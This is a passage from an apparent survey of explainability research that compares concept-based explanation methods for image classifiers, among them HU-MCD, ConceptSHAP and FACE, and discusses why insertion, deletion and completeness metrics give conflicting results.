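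Results for concept-based methods also conflict. HU-MCD beat MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues deleted concepts from pictures, but Kumar and Ahuja found HU-MCD ahead on SURF only when both methods used few concepts. ConceptSHAP's concepts were the most complete by Yeh and colleagues' measure, yet on SURF they gave the network's label only 6.3% of the time. Kumar and Ahuja had adapted ConceptSHAP to choose five concepts per class from a shared pool of 100, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

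*FACE* reports an insertion score of 0.971 on portraits in four classes, such as grey hair or wearing a hat, which is close to its result on ImageNet. The deletion score was only 0.635, compared with 0.891 on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that with so few classes, a few concepts are enough for a correct prediction, while removing them may not disrupt it. The deletion score may also be low because a network that always gives the same answer is right for a quarter of the pictures if the four classes are equally common. If accuracy never falls below 25%, the deletion score with 25 concepts can't exceed about 0.72.

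Shanklin and colleagues' argument explains conflicts between tests that measure different things, but some conflicts are measurement errors. In Kumar and Ahuja's check, for example, the surrogate of Yeh and colleagues rated random concepts above perfect ones, which no intended use of the explanation would justify.
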